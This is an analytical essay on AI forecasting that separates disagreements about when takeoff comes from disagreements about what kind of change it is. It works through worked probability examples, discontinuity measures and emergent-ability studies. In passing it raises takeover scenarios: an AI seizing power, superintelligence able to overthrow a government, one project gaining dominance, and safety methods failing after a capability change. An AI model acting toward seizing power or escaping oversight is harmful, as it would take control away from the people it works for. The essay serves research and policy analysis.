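# Separating disagreements about when AI takeoff comes from disagreements about what kind of change it is

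## The two disagreements and the methods proposed for them

AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Some writers instead use the term for the period in which AI's effects transform the world, which may begin later and last longer. People disagree about the timing of takeoff, meaning the date at which AI reaches some named milestone, and about its nature, meaning what kind of change it will be, such as a break with all earlier progress or the same progress at a faster pace. These disagreements are easy to confuse because most published forecasts are dates, which the literature calls "timelines". Intelligence agencies have written procedures for breaking down contested judgements, called structured analytic techniques, which might help to tell which disagreement a given argument is about.

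### The basic terms

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field for the US research institute RAND, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that does at least as well as people at most economically valuable work across many fields. (Language models drafted most of the review's text; the researchers directed and checked it.) Other writers use more or less demanding definitions, and the predicted date changes with the definition. The review cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the middle estimate was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

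Transformative AI is defined by its effects. Holden Karnofsky defined it in 2016 as AI that causes a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Later forecasters often use a measurable threshold, such as a tenfold acceleration of economic growth. A company could in principle have AGI on its own servers for years before anything transformative happened outside the company. Superintelligence is AI whose cognitive abilities substantially exceed those of humans in virtually every domain.

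An intelligence explosion is rapid growth in AI capability caused by AI improving AI. Once AI systems do much of the work of AI research, each generation helps build the next one sooner, and years of progress might fit into months or weeks. The idea goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good in the 1960s, and people now often call the mechanism recursive self-improvement. An intelligence explosion is a process, while AGI and superintelligence are milestones. Someone can be convinced that an intelligence explosion will follow AGI without having an opinion about which year it will happen.

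### How one disagreement passes for the other

Public discussion tends to combine claims about when takeoff will come with claims about what kind of change it will be. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported for the defence news site Defense One that experts think superintelligence may arrive as soon as next year. The article's summary line adds a mechanism, a "runaway loop" in which AI speeds up research. A reader who doubts the loop will probably answer "not next year", and will then appear to disagree about the date rather than the mechanism.

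Two finance ministry officials, Ruth and Tomas, might seem to disagree about when AGI will arrive. Ruth says by 2029, and Tomas says 2044 at the earliest. Ruth means the first system, inside one company, that can do most office work. Tomas also expects that system by 2029, but he wouldn't call it the arrival of AGI, because he thinks firms will need fifteen years to reorganise around it, much as factories once did around electric motors. Ruth expects no such wait, because she thinks the first system will help build a far better one and the economy will be unrecognisable by 2031. They agree on when the first system will be built but disagree about what will happen afterwards.

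Ingrid and Paulo disagree only about when AI takeoff will happen, although they believe they disagree about what AI is. Ingrid calls it an ordinary technology, like a better spreadsheet, while Paulo calls it a rupture in history. But when a colleague asks what will happen once AI can do AI research without human help, both answer that within months progress will be too fast for anyone to keep up with. Paulo expects AI to reach that point in 2028. Ingrid expects it in the 2060s, and her spreadsheet comparison described the decades before then.

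In a third case, which is more common than it should be, there is no disagreement. Sarma and colleagues describe a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045. Both may be right, because the researcher is forecasting when a capability will exist and the economist is forecasting when it will affect society, and deployment comes in between. Ruth and Tomas started with the same confusion, but they still disagreed once it was cleared up.

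Real arguments usually mix questions of timing with questions about the nature of the change. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, divides the view of those who expect superintelligence soon into three claims: imminent recursive self-improvement, imminent superintelligence and imminent transformation of the world. Williams separates two parts of each claim: where AI is going, and how quickly and on what scale it will get there. Williams sympathises with the sceptics but thinks their best arguments address only speed and scale. This distinction is useful, but it differs from the one between timing and nature, since "speed" can mean how soon the process starts or how fast it then goes. A sceptic who expects self-improvement to be slow and one who expects it to be distant could both agree with Williams's summary.

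### Why the difference matters for decisions

If AGI arrives in 2050 and superintelligence follows four months later, the change is late but abrupt. A government in 2026 has twenty-four years to prepare, but will have almost no time to react. It will need to have everything in place beforehand, such as staff who can evaluate the systems, access to the laboratories and the legal power to call a halt. Employment statistics would come out after the event, too late to serve as a warning.

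If the change is early but gradual, with AGI in 2028 and effects that spread over the following twenty years, the same government has little time to prepare but plenty of time to learn. It can watch which jobs disappear, try a retraining scheme and drop it if it fails.

The two cases reward different habits, and the advice from Sarma and colleagues shows how easy it is to mistake which disagreement a policy depends on. They recommend that each policy respond to the evidence most relevant to it. Security measures should follow demonstrated capabilities, since a model that can help design a dangerous pathogen is a concern from the day it exists, whether or not anyone sells it. Policies on labour and education can follow observed economic effects. This is sensible, but they also describe a wait-and-see approach to workforce adjustment as one that assumes longer timelines, when it seems to depend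 at least as much on the change being gradual. Waiting works if there is enough time between the first effects and the large ones to notice the change and respond. An early, gradual change would leave that time, but an abrupt one wouldn't, even if it came after many quiet years.

Sarma and colleagues note that annual assessments will be too slow if transformative capabilities emerge in the late 2020s, and they ask for monitoring systems that can detect jumps as well as extrapolate trends. Frequent measurement responds to an early date, but detecting jumps responds to a possible discontinuity and would be useful even if AGI were decades off.

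One reply is that a careful planner need not choose. On dates, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, rejects any plan that presumes there will be more time than 2027 allows, and any plan that presumes the crucial events will come in 2027 and has no fallback if they don't. The same test could apply to the kind of change, so that a plan should work in both a jump and a slow climb. Some measures pass on every count. Sarma and colleagues give the examples of technical expertise in government and the capacity to evaluate AI systems, which are hard to argue with.

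Not every precaution passes, and preparation has downsides. Sarma and colleagues list several that are diffuse and easy to overlook: rules that large firms can afford and start-ups can't, barriers to open-source development, and research that nobody pursues. A planner who can't take every precaution needs to know which belief each one depends on. There is also some evidence that confusing the two disagreements affects policy recommendations. In wargames held in 2024, participants' advice varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much lead time they believed they had.

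### Structured analytic techniques

Intelligence analysts have long faced similar conditions, with thin and ambiguous evidence, no chance to rerun events, and confident colleagues who disagree. Artner, Girven and Bruce (2017), in *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, describe structured analytic techniques as ways of organising and stimulating thought about such problems, often with step-by-step instructions. A US government guide sorts them into three families: diagnostic techniques for making assumptions and arguments explicit, contrarian techniques for challenging the prevailing view, and imaginative techniques for developing new perspectives and scenarios. For example, an analyst might list and question every assumption behind a judgement, or compare all the evidence with several rival explanations at once.

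The techniques predate the Iraq war, and the Joint Military Intelligence College published a study of structured hypothesis testing in 2000, but the war expanded their use. In 2002, US agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme, but inspectors found no stockpiles after the 2003 invasion. In the years that followed, as Artner and colleagues recount, the Central Intelligence Agency vigorously promoted structured analysis and the systematic review of alternative hypotheses. The Defense Intelligence Agency began training all its new analysts in four key techniques. Marine Corps Intelligence worked with RAND on a set of 28 models and methods for the battlefield, and the 2014 National Intelligence Strategy called for methods that challenge long-standing assumptions.

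The agencies' reasoning was partly psychological. Experts on analytic method had traced recurrent intelligence failures to habits of thought, and the techniques were designed to counter those habits. Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that fits what you already believe. Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first important piece of information you receive. Analysts may also settle on the first plausible hypothesis or drift towards their group's consensus. These habits are not limited to intelligence analysts. Sarma and colleagues observe that AI forecasters and AI laboratories share social networks and incentives, so their errors may well be correlated, and that people readily anchor on a strikingly early date or a comfortably late one.

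The other reason was transparency, which bears more directly on arguments about takeoff. If analysts show how they reached a conclusion, a reader can put in different assumptions and see whether the conclusion still holds. A date alone doesn't allow this, because "2029" could rest on a trend line, a belief in runaway self-improvement, or a generous definition of AGI. Sarma and colleagues want forecasting research to establish whether experts disagree about facts, theoretical models or values, and they consider this more important than reaching consensus.

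Wide adoption is weak evidence that a method works. When Artner and colleagues interviewed managers, analysts and methods specialists in 2014, they found no agency that routinely measured how the techniques affected the quality of its analysis. The case for the techniques rested largely on what Richards Heuer and Randolph Pherson, who wrote about them, called face validity, meaning that a technique is designed to counter a known weakness in human thinking and appears to help.

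### Probability, conditional probability and cruxes

Forecasters express how strongly they expect something as a probability from 0 (impossible) to 1 (certain), or as a percentage. A forecaster's median date is the year by which they give the milestone an even chance of arriving. Two forecasters can share a median date and still disagree greatly about how likely the milestone is to arrive in the next three years.

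A conditional probability is the probability of one thing on the supposition that another is true. Suppose a forecaster pictures 100 equally likely futures. In 40 of them AGI arrives before 2030, and in 30 of those 40 superintelligence follows within a year. In the remaining 60 AGI arrives later, and superintelligence follows within a year in only 15. Call the quick succession "abrupt" and arrival before 2030 "early". The overall probability of an abrupt change is 45 in 100, or 45%. On the supposition of an early arrival it is higher:

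P(abrupt | early) = P(abrupt and early) / P(early) = 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75

The vertical bar means "given". For late arrivals, the same calculation gives 15/60, or 25%. This forecaster's beliefs about timing and nature depend on each other, since news about the date would alter the kind of change they expect. If both figures had been 45%, the two beliefs would have been independent. The order of the terms also matters, because the probability of an early arrival given an abrupt change is a different quantity, 30/45 or about 67%.

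Published forecasts contain such conditions, sometimes explicitly. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), a post for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, includes among its methods a simple model by the researcher Tom Davidson. The model puts superintelligence about a year away, conditional on a "software-only singularity", an intelligence explosion driven by better software without more hardware. The model gives no date for anyone who rejects that condition. Their disagreement with the model's users is about whether software progress can sustain itself in that way, which is a question about the nature of takeoff rather than whether it happens in 2027 or 2028.

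A question of this sort is a crux, meaning that its answer would change a person's view on the larger matter. Many questions people argue about are not cruxes, because people would keep their conclusion whatever the answer. Sarma and colleagues name three cruxes in the debate over AGI: whether larger versions of present methods will be enough to reach it, how quickly its capabilities will spread through the economy, and how quickly capabilities will grow once AI has reached human level. They define cruxes as questions that affect estimates of when AGI will arrive. This definition fits the first question well but the third rather poorly, because growth beyond human level comes after AGI arrives. They themselves remark that reaching AGI soon does not imply a discontinuous path from there to superhuman ability.

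Forecasts made in late 2026 differed by decades. In November, Lifland and colleagues gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. In an interview with Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave a 1 in 3 chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, had a median of 2050 for the year in which most of its members would agree that AGI exists. The late dates deserve somewhat less weight, because Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that AI experts had underestimated progress over the previous eighteen months, and that the forecasters with the best records in geopolitics had underestimated it even more.

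## What "when" and "what kind" each mean

Those three forecasts are about three different events, and the last depends partly on who sits on the panel. Some of the gap between 2028 and 2050 therefore comes from which event each forecaster chose to predict.

### Naming the milestone

A claim about timing needs to name a milestone and give the probability that it arrives in each year, leaving some probability that it never arrives. The milestones people use fall into three groups.

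Capability milestones concern what some system can do, wherever it is. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, a post from the Modeling Transformative AI Risks project, uses the milestone of "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), meaning machines that can do, or quickly learn to do, almost all the economically relevant information processing that people do.

Deployment milestones concern what AI is doing in the world. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, the forecaster Ajeya Cotra describes "self-sufficient AI", which has the mines, factories, chip plants and robots to keep growing its own population without any human labour. It would carry on even if a plague killed everyone. Software alone can't reach this milestone because it also requires building robots.

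Milestones of social transformation are defined by AI's effects on society, such as a tenfold acceleration of economic growth. Capability, deployment and transformation don't have to come strictly in that order and can overlap. For example, AI could change the economy while still well short of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), and some people expect it to.

The choice of milestone also affects how long a takeoff seems to last. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, suspects that people who expect AGI within a year or two tend to have a mild version of it in mind, which exaggerates the length of the takeoff they expect. Suppose someone expects a mild AGI in 2027, a demanding one in 2031 and superintelligence in 2032. Their takeoff lasts five years if they call the first system AGI, and one year if they call the second one AGI.

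### Four claims about the kind of change

People who say that AI will be a different kind of change may mean that some measure will jump. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, by a research group that looks for lessons about AI in the history of technology, counts an advance as a discontinuity if it pushes a measure well above what past progress would have predicted. The group expresses the size of the jump in years. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives an example in which a measure has been rising by 2 units a year and stood at 600 five years ago. A new invention takes it to 800:

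discontinuity = (800 − 600) / 2 − 5 = 95 years

An invention that delivers a hundred years of progress in five is 95 years early. AI Impacts ignores jumps of less than ten years and calls those of a hundred years or more large. It reserves "robust" for clear departures from an established trend, because it isn't surprising when a point falls off a trend line drawn through sparse or noisy data.

Another claim is that the change will speed itself up. The MTAIR project expects AI to cause an intelligence explosion through better software if improvements don't become steeply harder to find, there is no ceiling just above human ability, and progress depends more on intelligence than on physical processes that can't be sped up. Better hardware offers a second route, in which AI designs chips that run more AI, and the number of AI systems explodes even if no single system gets smarter. AI Impacts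 points out that such a loop is not strictly a discontinuity, because each step is only a little faster than the last, though people living through it might find the difference hard to appreciate.

A third claim is about concentration. CeSIA's *Takeoff*, a textbook chapter from a French AI safety centre, calls a takeoff unipolar if one system or organisation pulls far ahead of the rest, and multipolar if several advance together.

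The remaining claim is that AI differs in kind from all earlier technology. This is the most common claim but also the least clearly defined, and it means little without the hard cases below.

*Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* sorts well-known positions by four cruxes. Three correspond to the loop, the jump and concentration, and the fourth is how fast the world economy grows once HLMI has matured. The table gives the project's reading of the views of the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, the economist Robin Hanson, Christiano and a generic sceptic.

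| Crux | Yudkowsky | Christiano | Hanson | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will there be an intelligence explosion? | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Will capability jump around HLMI, apart from any self-improvement? | Yes | No | No | No |
| How will the economy grow afterwards? | Ever faster, with no significant doublings on the way | Ever faster, with complete doublings of about a year on the way | Doubling every few weeks or months | Doubling every few years or more slowly |
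| Will many systems have comparable power? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The table has no dates, and any of the four could add 2030 or 2130 to their column without contradiction. Hanson and the sceptic agree on three of the cruxes but expect very different worlds, because an economy can settle into much faster growth without a runaway loop. Yudkowsky and Christiano both expect an explosion but disagree about what comes before it and who will lead.

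The project treats the jump and the self-improvement loop separately because either could happen without the other. A jump without the loop might come from adding a last missing part. Someone who has done 99% of the work of copying a human brain into a computer presumably has far less than 99% of a working mind, so the last 1% of the work would seem to produce all of the ability. A loop without a jump might start slowly, well after HLMI, and build up over several doublings.

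### Takeoff speed

Takeoff speed is the time between two named milestones, which in Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* are AGI and superintelligence. Knowing this length of time does not settle any of the four claims. A nine-month takeoff could be smooth throughout, or it could consist of eight months of little change followed by a jump. It could come from AI improving AI or from a very large purchase of chips, and one laboratory could be ahead or ten could be about equally advanced.

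In 2018, Christiano proposed a test based on world economic output instead of AGI. Takeoff is slow if output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. If no such four-year period comes before the one-year doubling, takeoff is fast.

An exchange on the forum LessWrong, *a slow takeoff might still look fast*, shows what the test requires. Suppose AI can do any work that people do, so that total output is human output plus AI output, and suppose AI output triples every year. If human output is 1, total output first doubles within a year when AI output also starts that year at 1, since the total then goes from 2 to 4. Four years earlier, AI was producing almost nothing and the total was about 1. Total output had therefore already doubled over those four years, with ordinary human growth adding a little more, so this takeoff counts as slow.

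If AI output grows tenfold every year, the one-year doubling begins when AI output is only an eighth of human output, because total output then goes from 1.125 to 2.25 times human output. Over the previous four years AI had added about 12%, which hardly anyone would call a transformation, so this takeoff is fast. The dividing line between slow and fast takeoff is roughly a tripling of AI output each year.

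AI output follows a smooth exponential in both cases. Christiano's test therefore measures how steep the curve is and whether the world gets a warning period of obvious upheaval, but it can't detect a jump in AI capability. If an AI system seized power while the economy was still growing at 5% a year, output might never double in a year under human management, and the test also couldn't be used to answer the question that originally worried people.

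### Why "slow takeoff" misleads

*"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* describes its author's long-held assumption that a slow takeoff takes more calendar time. Christiano had popularised the term while expecting the change to be both smoother and later, so the two ideas became linked. The post argues that smooth takeoffs should, if anything, finish sooner, because useful early AI helps build later AI.

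Suppose superintelligence needs twenty more years of research at today's pace. If AI contributes nothing until the work is finished, superintelligence arrives in twenty years and the change is sharp. If AI tools instead double the pace after a quarter of the work is done, and double it again at the halfway point, the first five years' worth of research takes five years, the next five takes two and a half, and the last ten takes another two and a half. In this second case, the "slow" takeoff, superintelligence arrives in ten years.

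A slow takeoff in this sense would still be fast by ordinary standards. CeSIA's chapter cites Christiano's comparison with an Industrial Revolution running 10 to 100 times faster. The chapter also associates slow takeoff with linear or exponential growth, and fast takeoff with growth that keeps accelerating. But the MTAIR table lists Christiano, the best-known advocate of slow takeoff, as expecting growth to keep accelerating until it reaches physical limits. A reader who learned the term from one source would therefore misclassify Christiano's view in the other.

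Replacing "slow" with "smooth" solves only part of the problem. One commenter on the post treated the length of the takeoff, the smoothness of progress and its predictability as separate matters, and gave an example of a takeoff that is smooth, short and late. Suppose more computing power leads all the way to superintelligence, and the first transformative AI needs 3 × 10³³ operations while superintelligence needs about 10³⁴. Both figures are far off, so the takeoff would come late, but they are close to each other, so the two systems might arrive a year apart. Another commenter reported that one person uses "slow" to mean more than ten years and another uses it to mean more than six months. That commenter prefers to name a start and an end and say how long the interval will be, because this is much harder to misread than a label.

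### Smooth in one measure, abrupt in another

Whether a change looks like a jump depends on the measure. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives a simple example. A model's underlying score z rises gradually with its size s, as in z = a log s + b, and a test records a pass only when z exceeds a threshold. The test result jumps from 0 to 1 at one size, even though the score rises smoothly through that size.

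The MTAIR project gives an economic example. Suppose more computing power takes a language model from 99% to 99.9% accuracy on some test, exactly on trend, but the larger model can plan a year ahead and run a company, while the smaller one can plan for a day and write news articles. Economic usefulness has then made an enormous jump that doesn't show up in the accuracy trend. We care more about usefulness, but nearly all the evidence on jumps concerns measures like accuracy.

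Researchers have disagreed about a real case of this kind. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. On the graphs, performance stays near chance up to some model size and then rises sharply. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring rule produces most of these sharp rises. If a model gets each digit of a sum right with probability p, and the test accepts only a perfect five-digit answer, the model passes with probability about p⁵. It passes 3% of the time at 50% accuracy per digit, 17% at 70%, and 59% at 90%. Over the same range, the expected number of wrong digits falls steadily from 2.5 to 1.5 to 0.5. A small test makes the rise look even more abrupt, since a model with a 3% pass rate will score zero on twenty questions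 about half the time.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on the GPT-3 family of models, using multiplication and addition. When they counted wrong digits instead of perfect answers, the same outputs showed smooth improvement. When they counted only perfect answers but asked many more questions, even the small models did better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, they found that two of the 39 preferred scoring rules, both of which give full marks or none, accounted for over 92% of the emergent abilities others had claimed there.

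This is strong evidence about the graphs, but it settles less than the word "mirage" suggests. Someone who needs the right total can't use an answer with one wrong digit, so the strict scoring rule may be the one that matters. *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, which defends the original claim, objects that nobody had shown how to predict a large model's strict score from the smooth scores of small ones. Without a way to do that, a forecaster can have a smooth curve and still not know where on it the useful ability will appear.

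Some jumps also remain when the scoring rule changes. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models on addition hundreds of times, changing only the random starting point. At many sizes, the models split into a group that could add numbers longer than any they had trained on and a group that couldn't, with few in between. The split remained when the researchers used a continuous measure of error. As the models grew, the share that succeeded rose mostly gradually, while the most common result jumped from failure to success. They found a similar split in a language model with half a billion parameters when they reset its final layers and retrained it 80 times.

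In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined the insides of models during training, using ten random starts for each of five model sizes. On a task that required repeating a sequence, the probability a model gave to the right answer stayed tiny, then rose sharply between one saved version and the next. At that point, parts of the network learned which places in the text to attend to. When the researchers copied those attention patterns into the earlier version, it immediately gained most of the ability.

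A model's average error can fall smoothly while a single ability appears abruptly, and the chance that a training run produces that ability can rise gradually with model size. Two forecasters could therefore look at the same training runs and disagree about whether AI progress is continuous. The experiments behind these findings used small models and narrow tasks, so they don't show whether general intelligence will arrive in the same way.

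### Nuclear weapons and large ships

Nuclear weapons are the standard historical example of a jump. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* measures explosives by their power per kilogram, relative to TNT. On the earlier trend, explosives would have taken about seven thousand more years to match the first nuclear bombs. Other ways of drawing the trend still give more than three thousand years.

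Early atomic bombs brought no obvious jump in the cost-effectiveness of explosives, or even an improvement. In 2014 dollars, TNT cost about $10,500 per ton of explosive power and ammonium nitrate about $5,600. An additional early atomic bomb cost about $16,800 per ton of equivalent power, or $111,000 if the cost of the whole programme is spread over the first nine bombs. AI Impacts calls this evidence weak, and the conventional figures cover only the explosive. Grace (2015), in *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?*, guesses that progress is generally smoother in the things people care about most, because they search hard for every small gain. But Grace also notes that one aircraft could deliver an atomic bomb, while the equivalent in ordinary bombs needed a great many aircraft and crews, so the cost of destroying a city may have fallen abruptly.

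Comparisons between AI and nuclear weapons often confuse a self-reinforcing process with a sudden jump in capability. Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, explains that people who compare AI to a nuclear pile usually mean the chain reaction. Little happens as you add uranium until the pile reaches critical mass, and then the reaction grows too fast for its builders to control. Ordinary explosives also work by chain reaction, so the seven-thousand-year jump in explosive power came from the gap between chemical and nuclear energy. The pile analogy is therefore no evidence about whether AI capability will leap above its trend.

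Whether a change counts as a jump depends as much on the trend it is compared with as on what is measured. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* found eleven jumps in the tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest warships between 1637 and 1876, each equal to between ten and a hundred years of progress on a linear or exponential trend. None of the eleven counts as a jump against an accelerating curve that heads for infinity at a finite date. People who believe in an intelligence explosion expect AI to follow a curve of that sort, so what looks like a jump to a sceptic extrapolating an exponential could be on schedule for them.

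AI Impacts considers jumps rare in measures that anyone cares about. In a follow-up, *a prior for technological discontinuities*, another researcher estimates that about 4 in 50 technologies would show a large and robust jump, and suspects that even this is too high.

### When a difference of degree becomes one of kind

The most popular argument for a jump in intelligence itself is the step from apes to humans. The evolutionary distance is short and the brains are fairly similar, yet only humans went on to do physics. AI Impacts replies that evolution was selecting for short-term physical and social success rather than skill at physics, and early humans may not have been far ahead of their relatives in that kind of success. Much of humans' later success may also have come from groups using language to pass on what their members discovered. On this account, individual ability improved gradually,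 while the abrupt change was in how knowledge accumulated. AI systems learn from what people have written down, so they may already have gone through that change, in which case the analogy would give little reason to expect another.

Novelty alone is a poor test of a difference in kind. The first example of anything takes a count from zero to one, which is infinitely many years of progress on AI Impacts' measure. AI Impacts excludes these cases because the first scooter of a given brand would otherwise qualify. It argues that an important novelty should also show up in a broader, older measure, such as the ability to turn resources into profit.

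*takes on takeoff*, a forum post on why discontinuities matter, centers on a more useful concern, that methods for keeping AI safe may work before some change and fail after it. The post separates a wholly unexpected breakthrough from two subtler possibilities. In one, a different sort of cognition begins to work once models are large enough. The attention patterns that Baherwani and colleagues found are a small example, since the network was doing something after the change that it hadn't been doing before. In the other, the cognition stays the same, but there is enough of it to have different effects. Some safety methods would fail in that case too, but others could rely on the parts that hadn't changed.

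This suggests a working definition in which a difference of degree becomes a difference of kind, for a given purpose, when a rule that worked below some point stops working above it. In an example from AI Impacts, boats improve steadily until one can reach the next island. The boatbuilder sees a slightly better boat, but its arrival may end an era for the people on the island. Both views are right, so arguments about whether AI is "really" a new kind of thing make no progress until someone says which rule is supposed to fail.

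### Cotra's case that the dispute is still about timelines

Cotra recalls that a decade ago people argued about whether AGI was twenty years away or more than a century. By February 2026, even people who doubted that AI threatened human survival often expected AGI within five or ten years, but the disagreement about danger and policy was as wide as ever. Cotra thinks this disagreement is "secretly still mostly about timelines", because the doubters expect AGI soon but think a transformed world is still a very long way off.

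To show this, Cotra fixes one date for everybody. Suppose that in 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of the scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries, robotics and spacecraft. Cotra asks how many years of progress, at the old human pace, those fields would then make in each calendar year.

On the fast view, AI improves its own software until it is vastly superhuman within months, then produces centuries' worth of technology in months or even days. The slow view also involves a feedback loop, but one that has to include factories, chips and robots, so the world becomes unrecognisable over several years and shows physical signs of change before 2028. Many sceptics expect neither, and think automated research might speed progress up modestly or merely prevent a slowdown. A century's worth of progress would arrive by about 2030 on the fast view, some time in the 2030s on the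 slow view, and around 2128 if the pace never changes. In an interview with Wilbin (2026), *Ajeya Cotra on whether it's crazy that every AI company's safety plan*, Cotra says there is a good chance that the world of 2050 will be about 10,000 years of progress away from today's, where others expect the usual 25.

A surprising amount of "nature" can be expressed as dates in this way. Takeoff speed is a gap between dates. A jump means that many milestones arrive almost together when the earlier trend would have spread them over decades. Concentration also depends partly on dates, because a project's lead is the time between its arrival and the next project's. If technology advances 200 years in each calendar year, a six-month lead amounts to a century of weapons development at the old pace.

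But the usual forecast of one date per milestone isn't enough. Suppose two forecasters both give AGI an even chance of arriving in 2030 or 2040, and superintelligence an even chance of 2040 or 2050. One is sure that superintelligence will come ten years after AGI. The other thinks an AGI built in 2030 would take twenty years to lead to superintelligence, while one built in 2040 would be superintelligent from the start. Their published dates would be identical. You'd have to ask how long the gap would be for each AGI arrival date to see that they disagree.

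Beliefs about the loop are harder to recover from dates. Two people could agree on the date of every milestone up to superintelligence in 2032, while one attributes the progress to AI that does AI research and the other to spending on chips. If governments banned AI from doing AI research, the first would expect a delay of decades and the second would expect hardly any. Conditional dates like these can express the disagreement, but only if someone already suspects that it is about the loop and knows which condition to ask about.

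So I think Cotra's conclusion is right about where the disagreement shows up but less right about where it comes from. Everyone in the thought experiment has the same date for automated science. Their later dates differ because they disagree about whether there is a loop and whether software alone can drive it. Some of the sceptics have no date for takeoff because they don't expect one.

Other questions can't be restated as questions about dates, even conditional ones. You can know that one project will lead by six months without knowing whether it will use the lead to rule the others or to sell them its product. Two people who agree on every date may still disagree about whether the safety methods that worked on the last system will work on the next one.

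## How beliefs about timing and nature depend on each other

A person's beliefs about when AGI will arrive and what kind of takeoff to expect usually rest on some of the same assumptions, such as how fast AI research is moving and how much AI can speed it up. Anyone who changes one of those assumptions will probably have to revise both forecasts. An earlier date can come with a more abrupt takeoff or a gentler one, depending on which assumption changed, so a person's date for AGI doesn't reveal what kind of takeoff they expect.

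### One date, two takeoffs

A simple growth law shows how two forecasts can share a date and have little else in common. It is only an illustration, and its numbers describe no real system. Let S be AI capability, which starts at 1, reaches human level at 100 and counts as superintelligence at 10,000. It grows at the rate

dS/dt = c·S^(1+b)

where c is the proportional growth rate at the start and b is the strength of the feedback from capability to growth. If b is zero, S grows like savings at a fixed interest rate. If b is positive, the interest rate rises along with the balance. With b = 0, growing a hundredfold takes ln(100)/c years. With a positive b, growing from S₁ to S₂ takes (S₁^(−b) − S₂^(−b))/(b·c) years.

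| b | c | Years to human level | Years from there to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 9.2 | 9.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 3.6 | 0.36 |
| 0.5 | 0.195 | 9.2 | 0.92 |

The top and bottom rows have the same date for human level, but the takeoff in the bottom row is ten times faster. A survey about the date alone would show no disagreement. None of the three curves has a jump. In the bottom row, the first doubling takes three years, and each later doubling takes 71% as long as the one before. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?*, a forum post on this distinction, calls such growth "continuous, but fast", because a single accelerating trend can produce a fast takeoff without a break.

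The top two rows share the same c, the present pace of progress. Two people who agree about that pace but disagree about the feedback will give different dates, one 9.2 years and the other 3.6. To agree on the date, they would have to disagree about how fast AI is improving today, with one thinking the current doubling takes 1.4 years and the other thinking it takes three. Measurement could probably settle that disagreement.

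In practice it's harder, because capability has no natural unit. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) gives the example of chess programs, which have improved roughly linearly in Elo points, the usual rating scale. But Elo is logarithmic, so the same progress is exponential if you measure the odds of winning. Similarly, if you plot the logarithm of S, the steady growth in the top row becomes a straight line, though it still takes 9.2 years to reach human level. Changing the scale can therefore change whether growth is exponential, but not the time between two named milestones.

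### Dividing a gap between two forecasts

Suppose Anna and Conrad each estimate the chance that AGI arrives by 2030, which they call "early". Anna gives a probability of 0.6 to an abrupt takeoff. She puts the chance of an early arrival at 0.7 if takeoff is abrupt and 0.3 if it is gradual. Conrad gives only 0.2 to an abrupt takeoff, and his chances of an early arrival are 0.4 and 0.1. Their overall forecasts follow from

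P(early) = P(abrupt) × P(early | abrupt) + P(gradual) × P(early | gradual)

Anna: 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.54

Conrad: 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.16

Anna's and Conrad's forecasts are 0.38 apart. If Anna adopted Conrad's 0.2 probability of an abrupt takeoff and kept her other numbers, her forecast would fall from 0.54 to 0.38, so 0.16 of the gap comes from their disagreement about nature. The remaining 0.22 comes from their disagreement about timing and would disappear if she also adopted Conrad's conditional probabilities.

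The answer changes if we make the swaps in the other order. If Anna adopts Conrad's conditional probabilities but keeps her own 0.6, her forecast falls by 0.26, to 0.28. Adopting his view of nature as well then lowers it by only 0.12. Averaging the two orders attributes 0.14 of the gap to nature and 0.24 to timing.

The order matters because an abrupt takeoff raises Anna's probability of an early date by 0.4 and Conrad's by only 0.3, so a change of mind about nature affects her forecast more than his. The two answers differ by 0.04 because the disagreements about timing and nature interact, and the average splits that difference evenly by convention. It is therefore safer to say that nature accounts for between 32% and 42% of the gap than to quote 37%, and timing accounts for most of the gap in either case.

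In other cases, the share of a disagreement that comes from nature depends on the order in which you change the beliefs. Suppose Anna gives an abrupt takeoff a probability of 0.8, and thinks an early arrival has a probability of 0.9 if takeoff is abrupt and 0.1 if it isn't. Conrad gives an abrupt takeoff 0.2 and an early arrival 0.1 whatever the takeoff is like. Their forecasts of an early arrival are then 0.74 and 0.10. If you replace Anna's numbers with Conrad's, nature accounts for 0.48 of the 0.64 gap if you change it first and none of it if you change it last. There is therefore no useful answer to how much of their disagreement is "really" about nature, even though both have given clear numbers.

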